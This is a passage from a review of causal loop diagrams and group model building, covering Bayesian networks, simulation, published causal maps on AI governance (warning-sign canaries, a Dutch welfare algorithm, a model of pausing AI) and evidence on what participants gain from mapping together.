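Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interview method were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This estimate is based on how only eight forecasters, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, expected to change their minds. The method also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. They didn't use a systems map, but a workshop's list of disputed links could shorten the interviews.

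### Bayesian networks and simulation

A Bayesian network gives each variable a table of conditional probabilities, with one row for every combination of its causes' values. On the incident map, four arrows lead into "reports filed", so its table needs 2⁴ = 16 rows even if each cause can only be high or low, and 81 if each cause has three levels. The modeller also has to remove the loops, usually by dating the variables, so that reports in 2027 affect the backlog in 2028 and the backlog affects reports in 2029.

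The network lets an analyst reason from an observed result back to its likely cause. Suppose reports fall, and the analyst thinks it equally likely that products became safer or that companies became quieter. Complaints then fall too. If the chance of that was 70 per cent with safer products and 20 per cent with quieter companies, the probability that products became safer is now:

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78 per cent

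The analyst could tell from the map only that both explanations were possible. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people could also take someone else's structure and fill in their own probabilities. If all eight experts did this separately, the organiser could see which link they disagreed about most.

Vandenbroeck and colleagues distinguish maps from simulations by saying that "causal loop models are about levers, system dynamics models are about levels". They add that simulations are less transparent and harder to communicate.

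Simulating the backlog loop can reveal a limit that the signs on the map don't show. If companies file 100 reports a month and officials can read 80, the backlog grows by 20 a month. After a year it contains 240 reports, and a new report waits three months. If companies file fewer reports as the wait grows, the backlog stops growing only when they file 80 a month. From then on, the number of reports reflects how many staff the regulator has rather than how many incidents happen.

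A simulation needs a size for every link, and nobody has measured most of these. AI forecasts could provide starting ranges. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested AI on 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The forecast ranges were fairly well calibrated, and wider for effects that were harder to predict. Economics papers may be a poor guide to how AI companies respond to a new reporting law, though, so modellers should test a wide range of values. Reinholtz (2025), in *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra*, argues that language models can remove much of the labour of turning a diagram into a working simulation. Metcalf and Schoenberg reported low pass rates on simulation building, however, which is a reason to have a modeller check the result.

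### Simplifying a large map

The obesity map has 108 variables and 304 links, under 3 per cent of the 11,556 possible links, yet it is too dense for most people to read. *Public health systems analysis* observes that places to intervene become harder to find as the picture becomes more complex. At a workshop described in *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research*, some health researchers thought the map too abstract and simplistic to capture complexity, while others valued it for communication.

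Vandenbroeck and colleagues advise readers to study the parts of the map before the whole. Their atlas of 34 maps opens with the full map and then shows the core engine, a few loops about how people gain and save energy. Later maps add four key variables, such as physical activity and the force of dietary habits, and then the variables one and two steps away from those. Others show one theme at a time or mark the links that experts considered strongest. The atlas also applies the map to four future scenarios, each fixing some variables at high or low levels. A team could do the same with the incident map, for example by assuming high public concern after a disaster.

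Another method is to remove intermediate variables. On the incident map, reports increase the backlog (plus) and the backlog slows feedback (minus). If the team removes the backlog, a single minus arrow can run from reports to speed of feedback, and the loop remains balancing. This works well for variables with one arrow in and one out. Removing "reports filed", which has four in and three out, would replace seven links with 4 × 3 = 12. The team should also keep any variable that it plans to measure or that somebody can control.

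Combining maps drawn by several groups usually produces a larger map. Rajah and Kopainsky (2024), in *A systematic method to integrate co‐produced causal loop diagrams*, propose using feedback stories to combine them. For instance, developers might write "response time" where regulators write "speed of feedback", but both could be describing how slow replies discourage reports. The combined map would then need only one loop for that story.

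### Getting the map to officials

Designers at Defra, the UK environment department, cite the obesity map as one that can overwhelm and alienate readers. Their alternative, which Public Policy Design described in 2025, grew out of a workshop in June 2023. They printed 150 findings about farming and the countryside on cards, which 36 colleagues swapped and arranged into maps. The designers avoided the term "system mapping" because it can put newcomers off.

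After the workshop, the team merged the maps and divided them into eight smaller, connected "system stories", each with a simple animation. They presented the stories as "opportunity areas" and wrote questions for policy colleagues that began "How might we...". They later concluded that officials often respond more to risks and mitigations than to opportunities, though they don't report a comparison of the two framings. For the incident map, "How might we speed up feedback?" could become "Slow replies may discourage reporting; how can we prevent this?"

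In *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report*, Susan Jebb (2017), who contributed to the project, writes that the obesity map influenced policy despite its density. She credits it with a more balanced view of how individuals and their surroundings contribute to obesity. England's first obesity strategy followed soon after the report and drew on its approach. But Jebb also found that scientists and policymakers still tended to focus on single initiatives. She thought the project's most tangible result was perhaps its economic model, which public health bodies kept using to study the health effects of obesity and the cost-effectiveness of remedies.

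Officials may also learn more from helping to draw a map than from receiving one. An undated case study by the Royal Academy of Engineering describes a programme for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on research security (protecting British research from misuse). Officials knew the individual rules but not how they interacted. In two workshops they used causal loop diagrams with researchers, universities, regulators and other departments, and in group coaching sessions they refined what they had learned.

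Officials said afterwards that they better understood the knock-on effects of individual measures, and they explained the approach to a national network of research security professionals. The Academy both ran the programme and wrote the case study, which relies on participants' praise. One official said the work was feeding into the department's longer-term policy, but the case study gives no example of a rule or decision that changed because of it.

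## How causal maps have been used on AI governance questions

Few published causal maps deal with AI governance, and researchers drew most of them on their own rather than in a workshop with experts. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for earlier work that applied established risk techniques to catastrophic risks from AI, and listed two uses of causal mapping, one on warning signs of advanced AI and one on regulation. More maps have followed, including a Dutch one that six people outside the research team helped to draw.

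### A map of warning signs

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, wanted to identify advances in AI that would warn governments of much bigger changes to come. They call such an advance a "canary", after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Their method, which first appeared in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), has three steps:

1. Ask experts for the milestones on the way to a particular event, such as the automation of many jobs.
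2. Bring experts together to draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. Pick out the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone.

Because every arrow means the same thing, the map needs no plus or minus signs. It is closer to a chart showing which advances depend on others than to a causal loop diagram.

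Cremer and Whittlestone's advice on questioning experts would help in any mapping exercise. Machine-learning researchers may have no special insight into what human-level AI requires, but they know where the methods they use every day fail. Psychologists can say which human abilities they find missing in machines. The organiser then turns each limitation into a milestone. For the second step, Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that experts either draw individual maps before a mediated discussion or draw one together, voting if they can't agree.

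They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities that economically useful work requires. An earlier study had asked 25 experts, from fields such as computer science and neuroscience, what was holding machine learning back. Cremer and Whittlestone took their milestones from those interviews, but drew all the arrows themselves and call the result "far from definitive". They identified three possible canaries:

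- The ability to represent what a system perceives as separate, abstract parts. They thought this might underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts.
- Flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations when new information arrives.
- The ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

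Their other example, on voter manipulation, is hypothetical. They suppose that people who run online political campaigns name the clumsy language of social media bots as their main obstacle, and then imagine specialists mapping the language skills bots would need to overcome it. Chatbots have since overcome that obstacle, so a group repeating the exercise would have to start from a different one.

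Choosing canaries by their outgoing arrows has the same weakness that Crielaard and colleagues found in other rankings, because the result depends on how finely the mapmakers divide things up. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that a poorly understood milestone probably contains several smaller ones, and that later research may add arrows that turn another milestone into a canary. Bottlenecks are less sensitive to how finely the map is divided, because splitting one into smaller steps doesn't create a way around it, although an unforeseen route would.

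They also concede that a wrong map could draw attention and money to the wrong research, and that a good one could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on next. A canary is useful only if it appears long enough before the event. Even so, they prefer an uncertain map to the likely alternative of scholars each relying on private guesses. They also prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they would set a low threshold for calling something a canary.

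Cremer and Whittlestone say researchers can only learn how accurate the method is by using it and tracking its predictions. AI has advanced enough since 2021 that researchers could now compare the order in which systems reached these milestones with the order the arrows imply.

### Advice to AI companies and a map of regulation

Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Their advice is for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks. They chose ten techniques and graded each as strongly recommended, recommended or encouraged. They graded causal mapping as recommended, Delphi surveys and risk taxonomies as strongly recommended, and STPA, a method engineers use to find hazards in a control structure, as encouraged.

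In one version of the method, a group lists events, sorts them into clusters, draws arrows between them and looks for central events and feedback loops. One example comes from a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid, where the events included missed deadlines and tenants not signing up. A company that wanted to classify its loops as reinforcing or balancing would first have to turn such events into variables, such as "number of missed deadlines".

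Koessler and Schuett suggest two main uses for causal maps. A company could map how dangerous capabilities affect one another and use the map to decide what to test for. Such a map could include, for example, whether a model that understands its own situation is more likely to seek power. A company could also map competition between AI companies. A map of the effects of outside audits, for instance, might help it decide whether to announce an audit in advance and whether the auditors should publish their findings.

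They see the main benefit as showing interactions that a list of risks leaves out, and they consider the technique fairly simple and quick. Mapping software also lets experts take part remotely and anonymously. They think this might ease worries about business secrets when the experts work for rival companies, but anonymity offers limited protection because the other participants can still see what each expert contributes.

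They name three drawbacks: leading a group through the exercise can be difficult, most of the software costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the map gives no probabilities. They assume that AI companies already do some causal mapping on whiteboards but give no example, so their recommendation relies on experience in other industries and on the two AI maps.

Koessler and Schuett's account of the canary map also shows how a map can gain authority as people cite it. They define causal mapping as something a group does together, and they write that Cremer and Whittlestone "found" three capabilities that may be crucial. They don't mention there that Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows alone, so a reader could easily mistake two people's hypotheses for the shared judgement of 25 experts.

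In the second AI map, from 2023, Losi looked for feedback loops in the regulation of AI risks. Koessler and Schuett pick out one link, in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation. If lower support then led legislators to pass weaker and even less effective laws, the loop would be reinforcing, and regulation could decline by itself after one bad law. A group that expected voters to respond to a failed law by demanding a tougher one would draw a balancing loop instead. On the incident reporting map, public concern always strengthens the reporting duty, and nobody has considered that voters might give up on the regulator.

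### Six people map a Dutch welfare tool

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, asked people from outside the research team to work on the map itself. They studied a program called Avola, which a Dutch city uses to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people have written into software from the welfare laws, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city publishes a register of its algorithms, with 18 in use and two retired, and classes the welfare tool as high risk. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system people could work out from the register and what hazards they would find if they looked further.

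Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, three of them on the governance of algorithms and one as Avola's product owner. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates disputes between citizens and the city. The other two came from civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Only two of the four city employees joined the mapping, so six people took part in it. None of the eight was a caseworker, a benefit claimant or one of Avola's developers.

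The researchers first interviewed the city's staff and drafted a map from the register and other documents. They also held a separate workshop to discuss the register with the ombudsman and civil society staff. They then ran two three-hour mapping workshops, one for the city's staff and one for the other four participants:

1. A 20-minute presentation took participants through an analysis of a different welfare system.
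2. The researchers handed out the draft map on large sheets of paper, with a worksheet of 11 questions. Participants spent 40 minutes alone answering the questions and writing on the map.
3. They then compared notes with others and continued to annotate the map for another 40 minutes.
4. The ombudsman and civil society staff also had a joint session to share what they had noticed.

Each person therefore spent 80 minutes on the map, and the workshops took 18 hours of participants' time in total. The groups produced six annotated maps, which the researchers merged into one, using colours to show what each group had contributed. The colours partly address the worry that a draft will anchor a group, although they can't show what the participants would have drawn on a blank sheet.

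The merged map is a control structure, not a causal loop diagram, so its arrows have no plus or minus signs. A reader can trace where a citizen's complaint goes, for example, but can't tell whether more complaints would lead to better decisions or just longer queues.

The groups noticed very different things. The civil society staff added complaint routes through the data protection authority, the EU AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman, which the register leaves out. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments, and whether those assessments still applied to the current version of Avola. The city's staff added the politicians. Aldermen commission both Avola and the register, rely on the risk assessments to approve or reject a system, and answer to the city council.

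The ombudsman staff added the least to the map, mostly putting in youth support organisations and counsellors. De Troya and colleagues think this was probably because they doubted that mapping would help with their work. One said that ombudsmen deal with "the human interest" and that looking at the system was "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

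Yet one of the ombudsman staff asked what would happen if a check failed because a citizen's records were out of date, and the researchers built their first hazard scenario around that problem. A facilitator who judged participants by the number of boxes they added would have missed this contribution. People who think in terms of specific cases might contribute more if the facilitator asked them to tell one citizen's story from application to appeal, then added every person and office in it to the map.

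The researchers considered the full hazard analysis too complex for the participants and did it themselves. They wrote four scenarios, which follow a wrong decision as it moves up through the system:

- **The caseworker.** Avola makes a wrong recommendation because the citizen's data are out of date. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and the citizen loses benefits. Caseworkers may also be short of time, or reluctant to write the report that justifies overruling Avola.
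- **The complaint.** The citizen complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. If nobody analyses complaints together, nobody sees that the same error keeps happening, and the developer never corrects it.
- **The ombudsman.** The citizen turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the program puts the law into practice. The city's assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" but doesn't describe them.
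- **The court.** An ombudsman or a civil society organisation considers legal action but has no evidence. When the assessment form asked how the city measures errors, the answer was that they are "so marginal that no number can be attached".

De Troya and colleagues conclude that the register alone would not have revealed these hazards. That is probably right, but besides participants' comments, they also had their interviews and the city's assessment, which members of the public would have to request under freedom of information law. The undescribed legal tests and the missing error figures both come from the assessment, so the study can't show how much the mapping added to what a careful reader of the same document would have found. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

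The researchers also acknowledge that the engineering method imposes its own view of a system, that choosing what to include is political, and that such maps are unlikely to address the concerns of affected citizens because they can't convey the human story. Another limit is that the study's five stages don't include a session for participants to check the merged map, so they had no set opportunity to object if it misrepresented them.

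Despite these limits, the exercise produced questions that a city could act on quickly. For example, the city could start counting errors and publish the findings of its risk assessments, since the register records only that the assessments took place.

### A simulation of pausing AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small groups for research projects, modelled how AI capability, public harm and regulation affect one another. No panel of outside experts drew the map. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe how the four of them began by going straight to simulation software. They ended up with detailed parts that they couldn't connect, so they started again in a different order:

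1. They wrote causal stories, which were short summaries in plain English of the feedback loops they thought mattered.
2. Some of them searched the research literature for evidence for and against the stories, while the others drew mind maps to connect the most important ones.
3. They turned the resulting map into a simulation. Where they couldn't specify a link, or the simulation did something unreasonable, they went back to the research.

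To limit the model's size, they included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop from one of the stories. Each story had to be about rules that limit AI capabilities and be supported by research. The model still became complex, so they hid some of its logic in code and grouped related variables in folders that users can open and close.

In the loop from incidents to regulation, more capable AI causes more harm, harm increases public anger, anger leads to regulation, and regulation limits capability. Only the last link is minus, so the loop is balancing. A second loop, through lobbying, works against it. As AI grows, the economy comes to depend on it, companies spend more on lobbying against a pause, regulation weakens, and AI grows further. Lobbying reduces regulation and regulation reduces growth, so this loop has two minus links and is reinforcing.

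The team's main conclusion is that the path from an incident to a new rule has many steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the pressure. If there were five steps and each passed on 70 per cent of the pressure it received, about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) would reach the end. If one of those steps passed on all of it, 24 per cent would get through. If that step doubled the pressure, because people saw the incident as a sign of worse to come, 48 per cent would. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore argue that transparency bills, such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act in the United States, could matter more than their modest content suggests if they help governments respond faster.

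They also built a much smaller model of something that feeds its own growth and a limiter that tries to catch up with it. The simplest equations that behave as they describe are:

gap = capacity − limiter

growth in capacity = a × gap

growth in the limiter = b × gap

Subtracting the third line from the second shows that the gap changes at the rate (a − b) × gap. Everything then depends on which of the two rates is larger. Take a starting gap of 10 units and let a be 0.2 a year:

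| Limiter's rate (b) | What happens to the gap | What happens to capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Doubles about every seven years | Grows faster and faster |
| 0.2 | Stays at 10 | Rises by 2 units a year |
| 0.3 | Shrinks towards zero | Levels off 20 units above its starting point |

As with the two bank accounts, the same causal loop diagram fits every case. The equations are not evidence about AI, so to find out which row applies, someone would have to estimate how fast AI companies grow and how fast legislatures respond.

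The full model has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It measures every variable from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means full AGI, the point at which the team says many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. It also treats incidents as a steady rate, although public anger often follows a single disaster whose timing nobody could have predicted.

WillPetillo and colleagues value the diagram more than the numbers it generates. They think the insight comes from having to state the causal structure, and that the simulation mainly checks whether the structure is consistent. Critics say such models create false certainty, but they reply that putting numbers on links exposed assumptions they had never examined.

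They also concede that combining so many uncertain claims makes the final result "somewhat arbitrary". They add to the problem by revising the model when its output seems implausible to them. A team that keeps doing this will end up with a model that matches its own views, so the match is no evidence that those views are right.

A sensitivity analysis would have helped by varying each number across a reasonable range to check whether the conclusions still held. The team names this as the next step and says it lacked the time and tools. Other equally reasonable numbers might have put a different variable at the top, so readers have reason to be cautious about the team's suggestion that the speed and openness of the response to incidents are among the most powerful variables for governance.

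The causal stories are the easiest part to reuse in a workshop because they need no software, and an expert who would struggle with arrows and signs can still write a story.

### City data and other recent work

*‘Unsolvable within existing regimes’* describes a project on data governance in cities that comes closer to an expert workshop drawing causal loop diagrams. Data governance, which covers who may collect, share and use data, only partly overlaps with AI governance. Researchers used the diagrams for scoping, before anyone designed solutions. Participants with different perspectives each made their own diagram. The researchers merged these into one for an interactive workshop, where participants looked for places to intervene and developed responses.

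The merged diagram had three parts, covering how citizens become sensitised to data collection, what companies do to meet citizens' needs, and why local governments struggle. The researchers report that the process allowed for conflicting views and let participants challenge existing political arrangements. This aim differs from reaching agreement and suits a question on which residents and companies want different things.

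*The Use of Causal Loop Diagrams to Explore People-Centred Data Governance* (2023) describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, in Australian cities. The researchers used causal loop diagrams in interviews to draw out each person's view of the current system, then in workshops to look for solutions. Interviews are easier to arrange than a group meeting, but people don't have to defend the causal links they propose against someone who disagrees.

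Disagreements then come to light only when somebody merges the maps. For example, a company might believe that more data sharing increases residents' trust, while residents believe it reduces trust. If the person merging the maps keeps just one sign, the other view is lost. In *Out of the Loop*, Bou Nassar, Yio and colleagues (2025) found that existing tools do little to record who contributed what. They built a prototype called Perspectiva, which shows diagrams side by side, marks conflicting links and names the contributor of each part. Experts who tried it said it made maps easier to compare and contributions easier to trace than static diagrams did. These are users' impressions, so they don't show whether a group would reach better conclusions with the tool.

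Some of this work has also taken place inside government. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that accompanies a 2026 conference talk, applies systems thinking to the risk of losing control of AI. Its author worked on such risk models in 2024 at what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. The author now does similar work at the Future of Life Foundation, where it informs strategy and priorities.

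This body of work is very small. Two people drew the arrows of the canary map, six annotated the Dutch map and four built the AI Safety Camp model. None of these three exercises had a mixed group of experts draw a causal loop diagram together in a single session. In the city project, a range of participants drew causal loop diagrams, but they drew them separately and the subject was data.

An official who commissions a half-day workshop on AI therefore has to rely mainly on experience from other fields, such as obesity and services for homeless people. More maps may well exist, because a ministry or company that draws one to plan its own work has little reason to publish it. But if a map isn't published, the next organiser can't learn what went wrong.

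## What groups gain from mapping together

Many organisers want a workshop to change the participants as well as produce a map. Facilitators claim four benefits: the group gains a shared vocabulary, its members understand each other's views, they come to agree, and they commit to acting on the results. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a regulator and a company lawyer may learn why they disagree about legal exposure and still disagree, and a group may agree on every arrow in the map but never act on the results.

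Participants nearly always say they gained something. The few experiments that compared people with and without a map have found much less.

### How researchers measure the four gains

| Gain | What it means | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Members use each word for the same thing | Signs of a common language in project reports |
| Mutual understanding | Members can explain how others see the problem | Survey questions about other people's perspectives |
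| Agreement | Members hold the same view of the causes or the remedies | Surveys, or each member's causal beliefs before and after |
| Commitment | Members intend to act on the results, and later do | Surveys, or later changes in the organisation |

Surveys are easy to run, but someone who has misunderstood a colleague will still report understanding them. It is better to compare people's mental models (their beliefs about what causes what) before and after the workshop. But describing these beliefs to an interviewer as causes and effects can change them before the workshop begins.

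### What participants say

Connolly and Doole (2024) asked whether mapping can build shared understanding when data, money and time are short. In *An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams (CLDs)*, they used a survey and interviews to study two scripted workshops on water management in New Zealand. Connolly's master's thesis, *Group model building to understand 'wicked' problems in New Zealand freshwater management* (2017), describes what appear to be the same two cases in more detail.

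One group asked what was causing *E. coli* contamination in Sawyers Creek and what the contamination affected. The other asked what influenced water quality and quantity in the Rangitāiki River, and what these influenced in turn. After two pilot workshops, Connolly settled on a process that needed only two people to run it:

1. Participants shared their hopes and fears. At Sawyers Creek, where some had never met, this also served as their introduction, so people didn't begin with their job titles.
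2. They looked at a small example of a causal loop diagram and discussed the question.
3. They discussed possible variables in pairs, chose the most important and sorted them on a sticky wall.
4. They built the map together on a screen.
5. At a second meeting, they discussed the loops and archetypes that Connolly had found in it.

At the end of the first meeting, participants rated five statements on a seven-point scale, and most moderately or strongly agreed with them. The most widely supported statements were that the process had helped them understand other people's perspectives, that the diagrams had increased agreement, and that the map would be useful later. Only three people disagreed with any statement, and one of them strongly disagreed that they had learned about others' perspectives.

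In the interviews, participants said they had wanted a different way of making decisions and found this one refreshing. They felt that the short, scripted process had brought them together as a group and improved mutual understanding, as well as producing a model. But they felt the map lacked the detail to support a policy decision on its own, and several wanted to know which factors mattered most.

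The survey can't show how much of this was due to the map. It asked participants whether the diagrams had increased agreement, but they hadn't spent a similar day without diagrams for comparison. In the interviews, they praised the small group, their active role and the independent facilitator, all of which a well-run meeting could offer without a map.

The Sawyers Creek group was smaller than the Rangitāiki group but produced nearly twice as many variables, and it gave a sign to every link except one. The Rangitāiki map had many links without signs, so Connolly had to state which direction each loop relied on. Participants felt they were being told the answer and distrusted it. The Sawyers Creek group accepted its loops at once. Connolly blames the Rangitāiki question, which didn't name a specific problem. But the Rangitāiki participants were also an existing group, and Connolly followed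 the script less strictly with them, so the question may not be the whole explanation.

### Six separate maps of Dutch ditches

A revised policy is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer, and *Improving Understanding of the Dynamics of Biodiversity Generation in Agricultural Areas* (Spekkink, Voorberg and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the Alblasserwaard, a Dutch farming area with a dense network of ditches. People there disagreed about how to improve the ditches as habitats. Officials stressed payments to farmers, farmers worried about their businesses, and ecologists concentrated on natural processes.

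The researchers invited 38 people, and 25 took part in six workshops in the second half of 2022. Each workshop had three to five participants, including farmers, bankers, conservationists and officials, who drew their own map. The researchers then merged the six maps:

| Stage | Factors | Links |
|---|---|---|
| All six maps together | 283 | Not reported |
| After giving similar factors the same label | 158 | 350 |
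| After removing redundant, illogical and dead-end links | 158 | 289 |
| After grouping factors under broader themes | 82 | 143 |
| After participants checked the map | 86 | 147 |

The groups drew few feedback loops. Two maps had none, three had between one and four, and one had 21, all versions of a single loop that a facilitator noticed and the participants confirmed. The merged map had 225 loops at first and 58 after the researchers simplified it. Many were near copies, and the researchers reduced the 58 to seven main loops.

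Merging maps can reveal a loop when one group draws an arrow from one factor to another and a second group draws the arrow back. Only one of the seven loops is balancing, and it concerns farmers' income. Managing a ditch for wildlife leaves less land for production and for spreading manure, so the farmer loses income and becomes less willing to continue. A payment that ignored this hidden cost might fail.

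But a loop that appears only after merging may be one that nobody believes as a whole. Thirteen participants therefore met in June 2023 to check the map. They added several influences and removed nothing. One addition was that farmers are more motivated when they can see results, which gave the researchers a reason to recommend monitoring wildlife. The participants may have removed nothing because the map was faithful, or because people find it easier to add a note to a printed poster than to cross something out.

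The researchers presented the map to organisations that were drafting a regional plan to increase the share of land covered by features such as ditches and lines of trees. The organisations decided to say more about education and involving local communities, and the revised plan promised workshops, training for contractors and lessons in vocational colleges.

The feedback loops had less influence than the list of causes. The plan doesn't discuss the loops around payments, and a representative of the farmers' collective said the existing schemes already covered the additional losses. Earlier drafts already included payments and monitoring. Spekkink and colleagues see the revisions as evidence that the stakeholders had rethought the problem. That is plausible, but there was no similar region without a map to compare with. Voorberg's institute, Naturalis, also collaborated on the plan, so the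 researchers were not outsiders to it.

### What reviews of many projects found

In *Group Model Building*, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom counted the results of 81 projects in which clients helped build a model. That paper was a working version of a review published as *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), which covers 107 cases.

| Outcome | Projects reporting it | Projects reporting its absence |
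|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 |
| Common language | 6 | 2 |
| Consensus | 27 or 37 | 3 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 |

The consensus figure is uncertain because the paper gives a total of 37 but its two subtotals add up to 27.

Shared vocabulary has the weakest support of the four gains. Seventy-three projects didn't report on common language, and Rouwette and colleagues found no support for the claim that modelling provides one. They defined common language as understanding the other participants, which a person could achieve without using the same words. In one of the two failures, teachers from different subjects spent three weeks learning to model. Afterwards, 70 per cent of them used models in class, but only models from their own subject.

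There are reasons for caution about the high success rates for the other outcomes. More than three quarters of the projects relied largely on what clients said, alone or in a group, as evidence of success. Rouwette and colleagues warn that clients and consultants may both play down failures to save face, and that researchers seem to publish few negative results. They also reply to critics who would discard such cases, pointing out that many describe changes other people could observe. About half of the projects that tackled real problems, 33 in all, led to changes in an organisation.

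Only two of the 81 projects used an objective measure of insight and agreement. Both found that participants had gained insight. One found no significant increase in agreement, while the other found that participants' views had converged on the goals but not on how to achieve them. A ministry's group could similarly come to agree that AI companies should report more incidents but remain divided over whether to protect the reports from use in court.

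Agreement didn't guarantee commitment either. In two projects, managers accepted the analysis of the problem but refused to back the conclusions. Sixty-three of the 81 projects went on to build a full simulation, so the totals are weak evidence of what a half-day drawing exercise achieves.

Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, reviewed the quantitative research and counted at least 45 studies since 1987. They found some evidence that group model building supports communication and consensus better than ordinary facilitation. But nobody had compared it with other structured methods for defining a problem, and there was little evidence for choosing one modelling tool over another. They called for more objective measures and more studies of real projects.

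*Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop* (2020) responded to that request by comparing interviews held before several community workshops with the maps the groups then drew. It reports greater alignment on factors, links and feedback. This evidence is more convincing than a satisfaction survey, but a group's map shows what its members were willing to draw together, and some may have kept their original beliefs.

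Researchers have to follow up with participants to find out whether changes in their beliefs last. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2013), in *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops*, assessed four groups just before a three-hour workshop, just after it and 12 months later. In *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building* (2014), the same team reports that delayed evaluations suggest a lasting change in mental models. This research is especially relevant because a three-hour workshop is close to the half-day format, but four groups are too few to show how often such changes last.

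### Comparisons with people who drew no map

A comparison group can show whether people would have gained as much from an ordinary meeting. In *Group model building wins*, Dwyer and Stave (2008) compared two groups working on a public planning problem in Las Vegas. One built a system dynamics model and the other had more traditional facilitation. Dwyer and Stave found marked differences in what the groups discussed and when, and concluded that modelling gave participants a better basis for decisions. But only one group used each method, so the differences could have come from the people involved.

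In the 2009 working paper *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues studied 26 groups of five business students. The students played managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits. Each student received information from one department, so the group had to pool it to see the whole problem. In 13 groups, a facilitator helped the students draw a causal loop diagram. In the other 13, a student chaired an ordinary meeting. Every group had an hour to choose a policy.

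The researchers then asked the students about the meeting, including whether the group had reached a common understanding, listened to everyone and developed team spirit. They also ran each group's decision through an existing simulation of the magazine. The mapping groups did no better on any of the main measures, including satisfaction and the simulated results of their decisions.

Students whose facilitator had moderate experience gave higher ratings for careful reasoning and participation, and were more satisfied, than those whose facilitator had little. This result is tentative because the study had only five facilitators and wasn't designed to test the effect of their experience. It still suggests that a ministry with a small budget should pay for an experienced facilitator before mapping software.

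The experiment was also a hard test for mapping. The mapping groups had only an hour to learn the method, draw the map and discuss what to do, while the other groups could discuss policies from the start. The case had only one major loop, so it may have been too simple for a diagram to help. With 13 groups on each side, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in decisions.

McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, used the magazine again to separate the effect of the diagram from that of the workshop. Participants either read minutes of a meeting, built a causal loop diagram, received a finished one, or received a finished one along with all the departments' information. Using a diagram did not affect how well they understood the problem's structure, how much importance they gave to critical information,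 or how confident they were.

Among people who built their own diagram, however, the ones who understood more were also more confident. If this holds more widely, people who draw a map may be better at judging how much they know, even if they don't learn more.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real groups. According to *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, the 93 students worked alone and only imagined being in a group, so they could not correct each other's arrows or explain what they meant by a word.

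Commitment and learning may not always go together. Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira (2016), in *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes*, compared group model building with an approach that combined several methods. Group model building produced more commitment but changed people's thinking less.

The evidence is strongest for mutual understanding, although most of it comes from participants' own reports. There is moderate evidence that mapping helps groups agree, mainly on what the problem is. Commitment sometimes follows, and whether groups gain a shared vocabulary has hardly been tested. The experiments mean that an organiser can't assume the diagram itself produces the gains, but they don't refute the field studies, because students with an hour and an invented job have less reason to listen to one another than farmers and officials who share a river.

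### How a shared map can mislead

A group can agree on a label that means different things to its members. On the incident reporting map, a lawyer may take "lessons shared" to mean formal guidance that companies must follow, while an engineer may take it to mean informal warnings between technical teams. Both would draw a minus link from lessons to incidents, and neither would notice the disagreement until the regulator had to decide what to publish. Merging maps increases this risk because someone has to judge which labels mean nearly the same thing, as Spekkink and colleagues did when they reduced 283 factors to 158.

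Facilitators reply that a good session brings such differences out. Connolly asked participants further questions about each variable during the sorting, and found that some definitions changed as they talked. But only two people ran the workshop, so nobody wrote a detailed description of each variable on the day, and Connolly had to rely on recordings and notes written up soon afterwards. A simple precaution is to have two people from different professions write down what a variable means before anyone reads out an answer.

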